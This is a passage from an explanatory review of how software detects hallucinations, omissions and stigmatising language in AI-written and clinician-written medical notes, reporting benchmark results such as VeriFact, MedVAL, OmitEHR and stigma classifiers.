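VeriFact did worse on the summaries that doctors had written. Even with the negative labels merged, it agreed with the majority on only 79.2% of single claims. The doctors knew things from the bedside and from other departments that weren't in the database. The same problem could arise when a doctor edits an AI draft and adds something the patient has just said, because the software can't distinguish new information from an invention.

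### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a summary into claims can change its meaning. One AI-written summary listed a chest X-ray, a heart ultrasound and other tests, then said they had shown no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model that split the summary turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. A heart ultrasound can't check for that, and no clinician would have read the original sentence that way.

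Splitting can also remove words needed to check a claim. If the splitter reduced the end of the invented summary to "Restart on 14 March", the judge would have no drug name to look up.

Checking whole sentences avoids both problems, but one label then has to cover several facts. The false claim about diabetes would make the whole first sentence of the invented summary fail, and the reviewer would have to work out which of its four claims was wrong.

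### Searches that miss the passage

Retrieval had a larger effect on VeriFact's accuracy than any other setting the researchers varied. In its best configuration for single claims, agreement with the majority was 70.9% when the judge received 5 facts and 88.8% when it received 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. When they limited the search to notes from the current hospital stay, agreement fell to 83.6%.

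If the search misses the right passage, the judge can flag a true claim as an error. It can also accept a false claim if it sees an old note that seems to support the claim but not the newer note that contradicts it.

The test records were short, with a median of 25 notes per patient. The median emergency patient in Wisconsin had 359 notes, so the same 50 facts would cover a much smaller part of the record. A model that accepts enough text could process all the notes for every claim, but this would be slower and more expensive.

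### Contradictory, outdated and copied notes

Even when the search works, the judge may have to choose between notes that disagree. One summary said a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. His doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection, though one note said his pain medication might have contributed. A nurse had recorded that he took the wrong drug, but not that it caused the confusion.

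VeriFact retrieved seven facts related to the claim, which stated an invented cause. The judge rejected the claim when VeriFact listed the facts by relevance. Listing the same facts by date, with the dates added, led the judge to accept it and give the nurse's note as the reason.

Dates matter because a statement can be true one week and false the next. A note from before the invented patient's nosebleed would support "takes apixaban", although he has since stopped. When Chung and colleagues tested their judge on single claims, agreement was 86.0% when the facts were in order of relevance without dates and 88.8% when they were dated and in order of time. For whole sentences, dates made no real difference. Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order and timing of the facts, but the results for single claims suggest otherwise.

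Copied errors are harder to deal with because VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. It removes word-for-word repeats of facts, but reworded copies of a mistaken diagnosis remain and can look like independent confirmation.

Finding a copied error takes medical knowledge or a look at the patient. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024) tests for that knowledge with 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error, for example in a diagnosis or a drug. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the program's task as deciding whether a text contains an error, finding the sentence and correcting it.

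*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives an example in which the text attributes a double beat felt over the heart to a narrowed valve, when the correct diagnosis is a disease that thickens the heart muscle. A good doctor could find this error without the patient's record. A check against the record would miss it if the wrong diagnosis was already in the notes.

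A program that did well on MEDEC could still miss the false claim that the invented patient has diabetes. A check against the record should catch it, so a hospital needs both that check and the kind MEDEC tests.

Two doctors did better than the models tested on MEDEC in 2024, but those models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Only 488 of MEDEC's texts are notes from hospital systems, and the rest are based on exam-style questions, so a high score wouldn't guarantee good results on a ward.

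### Grading the whole summary

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method in which the judge reads the source and the AI-written text, lists the errors and assigns the whole text one of four risk levels. At the top two levels, an expert must review or rewrite the text. The researchers tested MedVAL on six tasks, including summarising radiology reports and consultations.

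The researchers wanted to train better judge models without paying physicians to label examples. GPT-4o wrote a normal version of each text and another with errors of a chosen severity, then estimated how far each version departed from the source. The researchers kept the examples where the estimate matched the intended severity and trained other models on them.

Twelve physicians then graded 840 AI-written texts, many of which contained errors the researchers had asked for. In one, the radiologist had found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the AI-written conclusion read "Suggestive of pneumonia". The physician gave it the highest risk level, while an untrained judge gave it the second-lowest.

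The training raised the share of safe texts that GPT-4o correctly passed from 86.1% to 90.6%, but lowered the share of unsafe texts it caught from 83.5% to 79.2%. Fewer false alarms don't make up for more missed errors if nobody else will read the summary. The training helped small models much more. The smallest Llama model caught 91.9% of unsafe texts after training, up from 8.6%, although it then wrongly flagged 44% of the safe ones.

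Aali and colleagues also report that the trained GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, within a margin they set in advance. That comparison used the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, a small sample for six tasks.

### Why most flags can be false

More than half of the texts in the MedVAL test were unsafe, and a hospital would stop using a product that produced that many unsafe summaries. If only 5% of a product's summaries were unsafe, about three-quarters of the warnings from GPT-4o without extra training would be false.

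The same thing happens with single sentences. In *CARE*, GPT-5-mini checked AI-written hospital courses in which 6.1% of the sentences were hallucinations, according to labels from the larger GPT-5. It found 85.7% of them and flagged 13.5% of all sentences. Its precision was therefore about

$$\frac{0.061 \times 0.857}{0.135} \approx 0.39$$

so about three in five flags were false. The researchers had chosen a cut-off that limits missed errors, and a stricter one would give fewer false flags and miss more hallucinations.

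Only 1.47% of sentences in the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked contained a hallucination, so the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 13% on those notes.

### Using the check to revise a draft

Software can use flags to rewrite the draft instead of showing them to a clinician. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks answers to medical questions and rewrites the claims it marks as false, for up to three rounds.

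*AgenticSum* takes a similar approach to clinical summaries. It first shortens the source, using a model's attention weights to select the important sentences, and a model writes a draft from what is left. For each sentence of the draft, the software measures how much attention the model gave the source while writing it, and uses a strict judge to decide whether the source supports it. A model rewrites the sentences that fail either check. The process repeats until the attention measure settles, no new sentences fail, or it reaches a set number of rounds.

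A small Llama model rated the summaries for hallucination from 1 to 5, with lower scores meaning less. AgenticSum's summaries of hospital stays averaged 1.88, compared with 2.11 for an ordinary Llama 3.2 model. For consultations, the averages were 2.08 and 2.20. These improvements are small, and a competing system, ConTextual, scored higher for factual consistency on both sets.

Human raters saw a much bigger difference. Twenty-three people compared a draft with its revision for each of three cases, and they rated the severity of hallucination at an average of around 4 out of 5 in the drafts and around 2 in the revisions. But the drafts were ones that contained hallucinations, so the survey doesn't show whether the system damages good drafts. Only four of the raters listed a medical degree as their highest qualification, and another four had doctorates, which could include medical ones.

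The design can also lose true information, which neither test measures well. The model that rewrites the sentences receives only the shortened source, so if the software dropped the sentence about the invented patient's lung nodule at the start, no later step could restore it. The easiest way to fix an unsupported sentence is to delete it, which raises the share of supported claims but may remove a true statement that the judge wrongly rejected.

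### Citations as a way to check

With a citation, the reader doesn't have to search the record but still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the summary. If the invented summary linked "with diabetes" to the sentence in the record about diabetes, the reader would see "No history of diabetes" within seconds. A link from "noncompliant" would lead to the two-hour bus journey, which the reader wouldn't learn about from a score of 6/7. If the software can't find a passage to cite, the missing link warns the reader that the record may not support the statement.

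Software that checks claims can show the evidence it used. VeriFact lists the facts it relied on and the type of note each one came from. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system that turns each claim into a database query and returns the matching rows of the patient's record. A physician can read those rows without understanding the query.

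The reader still has to open the link and read the passage. The nurse's note about Ambien would look like a good citation for the claim about the patient's confusion because it mentions both drugs, but it doesn't support the claim. An old note listing apixaban would look just as convincing unless the link showed its date, and even then the reader might need to check whether a later note changed the prescription.

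## How does software find what a summary leaves out?

To find omissions, software has to start from the patient's record, decide which facts belong in the summary, and check whether each one appears in it. Simply asking a model whether anything is missing works poorly. Models do better when given a list of specific facts to look for, but even the best methods miss most omissions when set to keep false alarms low.

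### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

If a summary leaves out a lung nodule, it has no sentence about the nodule for a judge to compare with the record. The judge must also decide whether each missing fact matters.

Language models struggle to find omissions even when they don't have to decide what matters. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and computer code, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. For comparison, they also inserted stray lines into poems. Three models found the inserted lines with F1 scores (a combination of recall and precision) of about 99%, but the same models scored between 30% and 74% at finding lines missing from poems.

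Fu and colleagues think these models miss deleted lines because they work by giving more or less weight to each piece of text in front of them, and a deleted line leaves no text to weight. Putting a marker at each gap raised the scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. A hospital can't use such markers, because it would need to know where the gaps were. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

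### Five hundred notes with one known flaw each

Fox and colleagues tested whether model judges have the same weakness with clinical notes. They needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Clinicians' notes of the same consultations are the usual reference for checking AI-written ones, but they also disagreed with the transcripts. They averaged 10.7 material discrepancies per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. Slightly more than half of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts.

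Clinicians' notes are a poor reference for detecting omissions, because an AI note that leaves out an allergy will look complete if the clinician's note leaves it out too. The omissions counted in clinicians' notes don't necessarily mean the notes were bad. A single model counted them, using a strict standard, and the British notes were meant to be brief.

To build their own answer key, the researchers had one model list the facts in each transcript and other models check the list. They then had the clinician's note revised to match the list and made copies of the revised note, each with one flaw. This produced 500 pairs of a revised note and a flawed copy. The copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered statement in 202. The main results use 495 pairs, 293 of them with omissions.

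The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. It graded each note using the transcript, without seeing the other note in the pair. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which differed in what they told the judge to check, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they prompted it once or eight times. They measured how often the flawed note got the worse grade, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.50. The last two columns of the table show how often each design flagged a note when there was no intact copy for comparison.

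| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Correct on added or altered facts | Correct on omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
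| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The range for omissions, 0.50 to 0.63, slightly understates the judge's performance because half of the designs never told it to look for missing information. But even the designs that did reached only 0.54 to 0.63. In the design that asked once for a score covering completeness, the judge gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs.

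The flag rates matter more to a hospital, because it never has an intact copy to compare with the note it is checking. The two designs that caught about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about 32% of the intact ones. The other six caught fewer than 10% of the notes with omissions and flagged intact notes at about the same rate.

Using software to repeatedly rewrite the judge's instructions did not improve its results on new consultations. Letting the judge reason before answering helped. In the design that asked once for an overall score, reasoning raised the result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs.

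The choice of model also mattered. With the same instructions, a Gemini model caught 19.9% of notes with omissions and flagged only 2.1% of intact ones. Gemini can't run with its reasoning fully off, which may explain some of its advantage. It was still far better at catching added or altered statements (90.9%) than omissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error isn't limited to one company's model.

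### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question with many specific ones. Their software works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists about 39 clinically relevant facts.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how much each remaining one matters.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
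4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Among omissions graded critical, it found 39.7%.

The last step matters because averaging the verdicts into one score would hide a missing fact, since one among 38 hardly changes the average. On a smaller set, intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes covered 92.9%. The software found 7.6% of the flawed notes with a cut-off on that average and 20.6% with the rule about critical facts, using the same verdicts and at the same false alarm rate.

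The other method uses a single instruction to a judge with its reasoning turned up. The judge lists the transcript's facts, checks each one and scores the note out of 10. Fox and colleagues flagged every note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of the notes that had omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. One run costs about 5 cents and three cost about 14, compared with 45 cents for the four-step software. But the reviewer gets only a score, whereas the four-step software names the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy. Checking the note for that one fact takes much less work than rereading the whole note.

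Neither method replaces a check for hallucinations. The four-step software is particularly weak at catching them, because a note can contain every listed fact and also an invented one.

### Facts that the note states twice

Removing a fact from a note was difficult because clinicians repeat themselves. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 55 failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

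Fox and colleagues therefore included 57 pairs in which the main statement of a fact was missing but a full restatement survived elsewhere. For instance, a note might leave an examination finding out of the "Examination" section but still mention it in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. Both methods failed on these pairs. The four-step software flagged none, and the single instruction flagged 4, about as many as expected from its false alarm rate.

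It isn't clear that either method should have flagged these 57 pairs, because the notes omit nothing if a fact may appear anywhere in the note. The researchers reply that the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading. That matters for a drug allergy, but less for a symptom that has moved to the assessment. Without the 57 pairs, the detection rates would be 30.5% for the four-step software and 44.1% for the single instruction.

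### How far to trust these results

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the four-step software they recommend. It also works much like the benchmark. Both use the same model to list facts from the transcript, so the software may have an advantage on this test that it wouldn't have elsewhere. Only one doctor, who is also an author, judged disagreements between the software and an ordinary judge. Without knowing which judgement came from which, the doctor sided with the software on all ten notes.

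The main finding is still worth taking seriously. The researchers published their data and prompts, and they report that the judge in Composo's own product did hardly better than chance on omissions (0.52). A deliberately crude fact-listing method, which used its own prompts and a different model to write the list, reached 0.82 when the researchers compared the share of facts each note covered. The advantage therefore seems to come from checking specific facts rather than from one company's software.

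The exact detection rates are less likely to carry over. The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from real scribes. Their audit of commercial scribes had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes. The four-step software flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes the audit had cleared. The single instruction flagged 85.1% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 44.2% of the cleared ones. Some cleared notes probably do have omissions, so the actual false alarm rates may be lower.

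With a new cut-off chosen on these real notes, the single instruction found 32.2% of the omissions at a false alarm rate of 5.2%. If 15.4% of notes have an omission, as in the audit, about half of its flags would be correct. A hospital would also need to choose its own cut-off, using notes that somebody had already checked.

### Important and not covered

An omission is an important source fact that the summary doesn't cover, so software can test importance and coverage separately. Coverage is easier to test because the software has a specific fact to look for in a short text. The record doesn't show how much the next clinician needs each fact, so researchers have estimated importance from a fact's effect on the diagnosis, from a model's assessment, and from what clinicians included in past summaries.

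*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) scores omissions by their importance to the diagnosis. GPT-4 reads a consultation and lists up to ten conditions the patient might have, then grades each fact's importance to that list as critical, important or other. A summary loses 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

A fact can also matter because nothing else points the same way. The model groups facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and a fact in a group of $n$ gets a uniqueness score of $1/n$. The only clue to a rare disease scores 1, while one of four signs of inflammation scores 0.25. If $i_f$ is the importance penalty for a fact $f$ and $u_f$ its highest uniqueness score, the total for a summary is

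$$\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omitted facts}} \max(i_f, u_f)$$

In one example, a woman complains of tiredness and the summary leaves out five facts. It loses 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness, a total of 1.8. The trip would matter much more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread.

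Three doctors agreed with the software 80% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the software's importance grade first and only had to change it if they disagreed.

The method suits the history section of a consultation note, whose reader is trying to reach a diagnosis, better than it suits a discharge summary. The date for restarting the invented patient's apixaban supports no diagnosis, so omitting it might count no more than omitting the cheeseburgers. The lung nodule would score 1 if the list of possible conditions included lung cancer and the nodule was the only sign of it. If the model listed only causes of heart failure, the nodule might score 0.1.

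*CARE* uses a model to rate each source sentence five times as essential, relevant or not relevant, then averages the ratings. It shows a sentence to the reviewer if the scores for importance and for missing coverage both pass their thresholds. This method needs no past summaries when it runs and can work for any kind of document, but the model has to rate every sentence in the record.

A model may also grade importance differently from a clinician. Fox and colleagues' four-step software also relies on a model's grades, though the model uses a written rubric. The doctor on their team regraded ten facts that had triggered flags and at first considered only one critical. After seeing the model's grades and more of the context, the doctor accepted six as critical and considered all ten clinically relevant.

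### Learning importance from past summaries

Doctors have written hospital summaries for decades, and each one shows which facts a doctor thought worth including. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues developed, learns from those choices. Their 5,000 admissions came from one academic hospital and had 2.9 million sentences in the notes. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's brief hospital course and gave it one of three labels:

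| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supports nothing in the doctor's text | 63.5% |
| 1 | Supports a statement there but adds a detail, such as a value or date | 30.5% |
| 2 | The doctor's text states the same fact | 5.9% |

The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict, from the notes alone, whether a sentence would get a 1 or a 2. This prediction is the importance score. The model uses the sentence's wording, its place in the notes, how often it recurs and the other sentences from the stay.

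For a new AI-written summary, the software ranks all the source sentences by importance and keeps the top $K$, normally 100. A judge gives each of these a coverage label on the same scale from 0 to 2, this time against the AI's text. The software reports the sentences labelled 0:

$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \operatorname{TopK}(\mathcal{S}; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{ s \in \mathcal{S} : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0 \}$$

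Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of source sentences, $\hat{B}$ the AI-written summary, $f_{\text{sal}}$ the importance score and $f_{\text{cov}}$ the coverage label.

The judge never checks more than 100 sentences, so a long record costs little more to check than a short one. Checking a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, depending on the judge. The alternative of having a language model rate the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much. Labelling the 5,000 admissions cost a one-off $678.

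OmitEHR's small model ranked a sentence the doctor had used above one the doctor hadn't about 83% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini also wrote the labels for this test, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians. On 300 sentences that clinicians labelled, GPT-5-mini scored 86% and the small model 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What clinicians made of its findings

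The stronger evidence for OmitEHR is a blinded review. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write hospital-course summaries for 25 admissions. OmitEHR and a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance each flagged the ten most likely omissions per summary. Two board-certified clinicians judged which were real and clinically meaningful.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
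|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR's lead is more convincing because it is larger by the stricter count, but it comes from the longer list of suggestions. For the top suggestion alone, at least one clinician confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's and 52% of the other version's. When the clinicians rejected one of OmitEHR's suggestions, it was usually because they thought the information didn't matter.

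The count of 5.64 may be somewhat too high. The software removes identical sentences but not reworded ones, so two confirmed omissions could be the same fact. Each suggestion also came with a short AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made it seem more important. The researchers included no decoys, such as facts that the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often these clinicians would have confirmed a false suggestion.

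The review also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find out, clinicians would have to read every record in full, about 580 sentences per admission. It certainly missed some, because it checks only 100 sentences per admission, and about 37% of sentences in the test records counted as important, or roughly 220 in an average admission.

### The invented patient, step by step

Suppose OmitEHR checks the invented summary. The record has only six sentences, so let $K$ be 4 instead of 100. The importance scores below are invented too.

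| Sentence in the invented record | Importance | Coverage label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with heart failure | 0.95 | 2 | Covered |
| Improved on intravenous furosemide | 0.85 | 2 | Covered |
| Apixaban stopped, to restart on 14 March | 0.80 | 2 | Covered |
| 8 mm lung nodule, repeat scan in three months | 0.60 | 0 | Reported as an omission |
| Irregular diuretics because of the two-hour bus journey | 0.30 | Not checked | – |
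| No history of diabetes | 0.10 | Not checked | – |

The software finds the nodule, but it would have missed it with $K$ set to 3. With $K$ set to 6, it would have checked everything and probably also reported "No history of diabetes", because that sentence supports nothing in the summary. A reviewer who looked at that report would discover the hallucination, even though the software was looking for omissions.

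With a larger $K$, the software would still not report the sentence about the bus journey. That sentence supports the summary's claim that he missed his diuretics and adds the reason, so it would be labelled 1, and the software reports only sentences labelled 0. The summary would still call him "noncompliant" and leave out the explanation, which could change his care.

### Does the software learn doctors' bad habits?

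The main objection to learning from past summaries is that doctors leave out things they shouldn't. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this creates gaps in their labels.

Occasional omissions by doctors shouldn't do much damage. If doctors mention a nodule like this one in 60% of summaries, the model learns a score of about 0.6, and the software can still report the nodule when an AI draft leaves it out. Habitual omissions are more dangerous. If doctors mentioned such nodules in only 20% of summaries, the nodule would rank below the bus journey and drop out of the top four, so the software would never check drafts for it.

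The gaps could also differ between patients. Suppose doctors usually record transport problems for most patients but seldom for those who need an interpreter. The model scores each sentence in the context of the whole stay, so it could learn that transport problems matter less when the notes mention an interpreter. The software would then protect patients who need an interpreter less well than others. Nobody has shown that OmitEHR does this, but Lin and colleagues don't break their results down by patient group, so it remains possible.

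A simpler version of the model, which scores each sentence separately, might reduce this risk. It ranks sentences almost as well as the full model (0.825 against 0.828, where 0.5 is chance). A mention of the interpreter in one sentence couldn't affect the score of another, but differences in how clinicians write about different patients could still affect the scores.

Asking a model for its opinion doesn't fully avoid the problem, because *CARE* sets its thresholds using labels that also rely on human-written summaries as a guide to what matters. Its guarantees also hold only on average across documents, not for each group of patients. The diagnosis-based method doesn't learn from a hospital's past summaries, but it can give too little weight to follow-up instructions like the restart date.

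A hospital could combine learned importance with a short list of facts that the software must always check, such as allergies, repeat scans and dates for restarting drugs. The software would then check whether the summary covers the nodule, even if doctors had rarely mentioned nodules in the past. To find omissions that the list doesn't cover, clinicians would have to read a sample of whole records and compare how many omissions the software missed in different groups of patients.

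## How well does software recognise stigmatising language?

Software easily finds well-known stigmatising words, but it is less reliable at deciding whether a word stigmatises the patient in context. The best detectors correctly label nearly all notes that resemble their training data. They do worse on notes from other hospitals, and where stigmatising language is rare, most of their flags can be false. Almost all the tests used notes written by people.

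### Word lists

The simplest detector compares a text with a list of terms and flags every match. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per note, and the reviewer can see which word caused the flag. "Noncompliant" is on many lists, so this method would probably catch it in the invented patient's summary.

The list that Zhou and colleagues used would also flag his heart failure, and it even includes "non-alcoholic". The table shows why such words need context. The first three rows are invented examples, and the last comes from real notes quoted in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026).

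| Word | Neutral use | Use that can stigmatise |
|---|---|---|
| control | "Diabetes control has improved" | "Has no control over his eating" |
| failure | "Admitted with heart failure" | "Repeated failure to attend" |
| states | "Patient states the pain began on Monday" | "Patient states he takes his tablets" |
| difficult | "a difficult extraction" (during a birth) | "a difficult historian" |

"Patient states" is the hardest of these. Many clinicians write it before everything a patient tells them, so in their notes it implies no doubt. But if a clinician reports the rest of the history as fact and writes "states" only about taking tablets, the next reader may suspect that the patient isn't taking them. A program would have to compare the sentence with the rest of the note to detect this.

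Landi and colleagues measured how often context changes a term's meaning. They took short passages containing any of 55 listed terms, some of them complimentary, and three clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatising, favourable or neutral. Of the 1,015 passages from obstetric notes in New York, 54% were neutral and only 19% were stigmatising. Of the 275 from discharge summaries in Boston, 60% were neutral and 27% were stigmatising.

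Lists also miss stigmatising language that uses ordinary words. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) studied notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. They counted misgendering as stigmatising, for example when a clinician calls a transgender woman "he", a word no list could include. Of 366 notes, 228 contained stigmatising language, and in 75 of those the only kind was misgendering.

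### Classifiers trained on labelled notes

A classifier learns from notes that people have labelled, then labels new ones. The simplest kind gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It can learn that "failure" is usually harmless, but it has trouble with words that are harmless in some contexts and stigmatising in others. Newer classifiers use small language models that represent each word in its context. *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* used one such model, ClinicalBERT, and reduced the labelling work by automatically searching for examples similar in meaning to those already labelled.

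Xue and colleagues tested several classifiers on 754 notes, including a comparison group. A recent contextual model was right about 83% of the time, while calling every note neutral would have been right 57% of the time.

Its false alarm rate differed by 15.8 percentage points between gender-expansive patients and other patients. Using a different cut-off for each group reduced the gap to 6.7 points with almost no change in accuracy. But to do this, a hospital would need to know each patient's group, and records of gender identity are often incomplete or wrong.

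### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model needs no special training to check text for stigmatising language. It receives the text, an instruction and sometimes a few labelled examples, and outputs yes or no.

Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tried this on 5,043 sentences from discharge summaries. Their main measure was F1, calculated from precision $P$ and recall $R$:

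$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Five models averaged 0.746 when asked a plain question. Telling them to think step by step raised the average to 0.775. The best instruction, which pointed out the suspicious word and described five signs of stigma, such as questioning the patient's credibility, raised it to 0.838. With that instruction and 32 labelled sentences, the best model reached 0.901.

These scores are inflated because 64% of the sentences were stigmatising. A program that flagged every sentence would have had an F1 of 0.78, which is higher than the plain question scored. The test also used only sentences selected by a word list, so it leaves out any stigmatising language that the list missed.

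In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) tested two small Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 3,643 whole notes. Human reviewers had labelled 1,783 of these notes as stigmatising. The researchers also varied the randomness of the output and whether the instruction included six labelled examples. The table gives the results at the lowest randomness. Its last column shows what the precision would be if 10% of notes were stigmatising.

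| Model | Examples | Stigmatising notes flagged (recall) | Neutral notes flagged (false alarm rate) | Precision if 10% are stigmatising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Yes | 94.1% | 52.6% | 17% |
| 8 billion | No | 15.2% | 1.7% | 50% |
| 3 billion | Yes | 28.9% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 3 billion | No | 2.0% | 0.3% | 40% |

Including examples in the instruction affected the results more than model size did. Adding them to the largest model's instruction raised its recall from 15% to 94%, and its false alarm rate from 2% to 53%. George Mason University, where Xavier works, describes the top and bottom rows as the largest model and the smallest, but those rows also differ in whether the model was given examples. The largest model, with examples, correctly classified 94% of stigmatising notes and 47% of neutral ones, while the smallest, without them, correctly classified 2% and 99.7%.

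In the test, nearly half the notes were stigmatising. If only 10% were, the precision of the larger model with examples would be

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.941}{0.10 \times 0.941 + 0.90 \times 0.526} \approx 0.17$$

so only about one flag in six would be right. The program would flag 57% of all notes, and a reviewer might as well read everything.

Many of the false alarms came from long notes full of medical detail. The models sometimes flagged neutral descriptions of illness, such as "controlled diabetes", and accounts of fractures or complications after surgery. The models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. A small DeepSeek model that could reason before answering was right on only about 60% of a sample of 300 notes.

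All of these models are small and now old. Chen and colleagues could not use GPT-4 or Claude because the data agreement barred them from sending records to outside companies. Current models may well do better, although the 2025 and 2026 models that Huang and colleagues tested still gave skewed treatment advice after rewriting notes to remove stigmatising language.

### Fine-tuned language models

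Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on labelled examples of one task. It takes more work than writing a prompt but usually gives better results on text similar to those examples. In Chen and colleagues' study, a small model fine-tuned on 3,543 sentences had an F1 of 0.931, against 0.901 for the best prompted model. Its precision was higher (0.95 against about 0.86), though its recall was 3 points lower. A hospital that can label only a few dozen sentences would lose fairly little by using a prompt.

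The prompted models' recall also varied less across patient groups. One fine-tuned model's recall for an age group differed from the median by up to 10.8 percentage points, while no prompted model's recall differed by more than 1.5 points for any group.

The largest of these tests, *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026), used 77,104 intensive care notes from a Boston hospital. It covered only stigmatising language about alcohol and drugs, so the invented patient's "noncompliant" would fall outside its scope. Each score below is the average of the F1 for stigmatising notes and the F1 for neutral ones. In the harder set, every note contains a suspicious term, but in some the term is harmless, as in a "junky" cough.

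| Method | All test notes | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | 0.680 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 prompted with guidelines | 0.890 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.970 | 0.896 |

The word search did worse here than it should have. Sethi and colleagues built the collection by searching for listed terms, reviewing the 42,641 notes that matched, and labelling 38,552 of them as stigmatising. The remaining neutral notes contained no listed term. Repeating the original search would therefore find every stigmatising note, with 4,089 false alarms, and would score about 0.95 on the whole collection. Their comparison search split notes into single words, so it may have missed two-word terms such as "alcohol abuse". The harder set is a better test of how well a model interprets context, and fine-tuning still does much better there.

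Sethi and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on notes from Wisconsin. It scored 0.978 on a sample in which half the notes were stigmatising, but only 0.759 on all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% were stigmatising. That was not far above the word search, which scored 0.699.

Even 0.759 makes the model sound more precise than it was. Nearly all the notes were neutral, and the F1 for those must have been about 0.99, which leaves about 0.52 for the stigmatising ones. If the model still found 98% of them, its precision was

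$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.52 \times 0.98}{2 \times 0.98 - 0.52} \approx 0.35$$

or about one correct flag in three. That is probably good enough for a hospital that wants to review its documentation each month, but a doctor who saw the flags while writing might soon ignore them.

An addiction specialist reviewed 93 apparent false alarms from the fine-tuned model on the Boston notes and decided that 10 of them were stigmatising language that the original labels had missed. The model was also inconsistent. It reversed 45 of the 93 flags when the researchers asked it to explain them.

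### Moving to another specialty

Landi and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on their obstetric passages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored an F1 of 0.34 when asked only for a label. Pointing out the word to judge raised the score to 0.78, and automatically improved instructions with examples raised it to 0.84. A version trained on medical text reached 0.87. The best result, 0.96, came from fine-tuning GatorTron, a model about 200 times smaller and trained on clinical notes.

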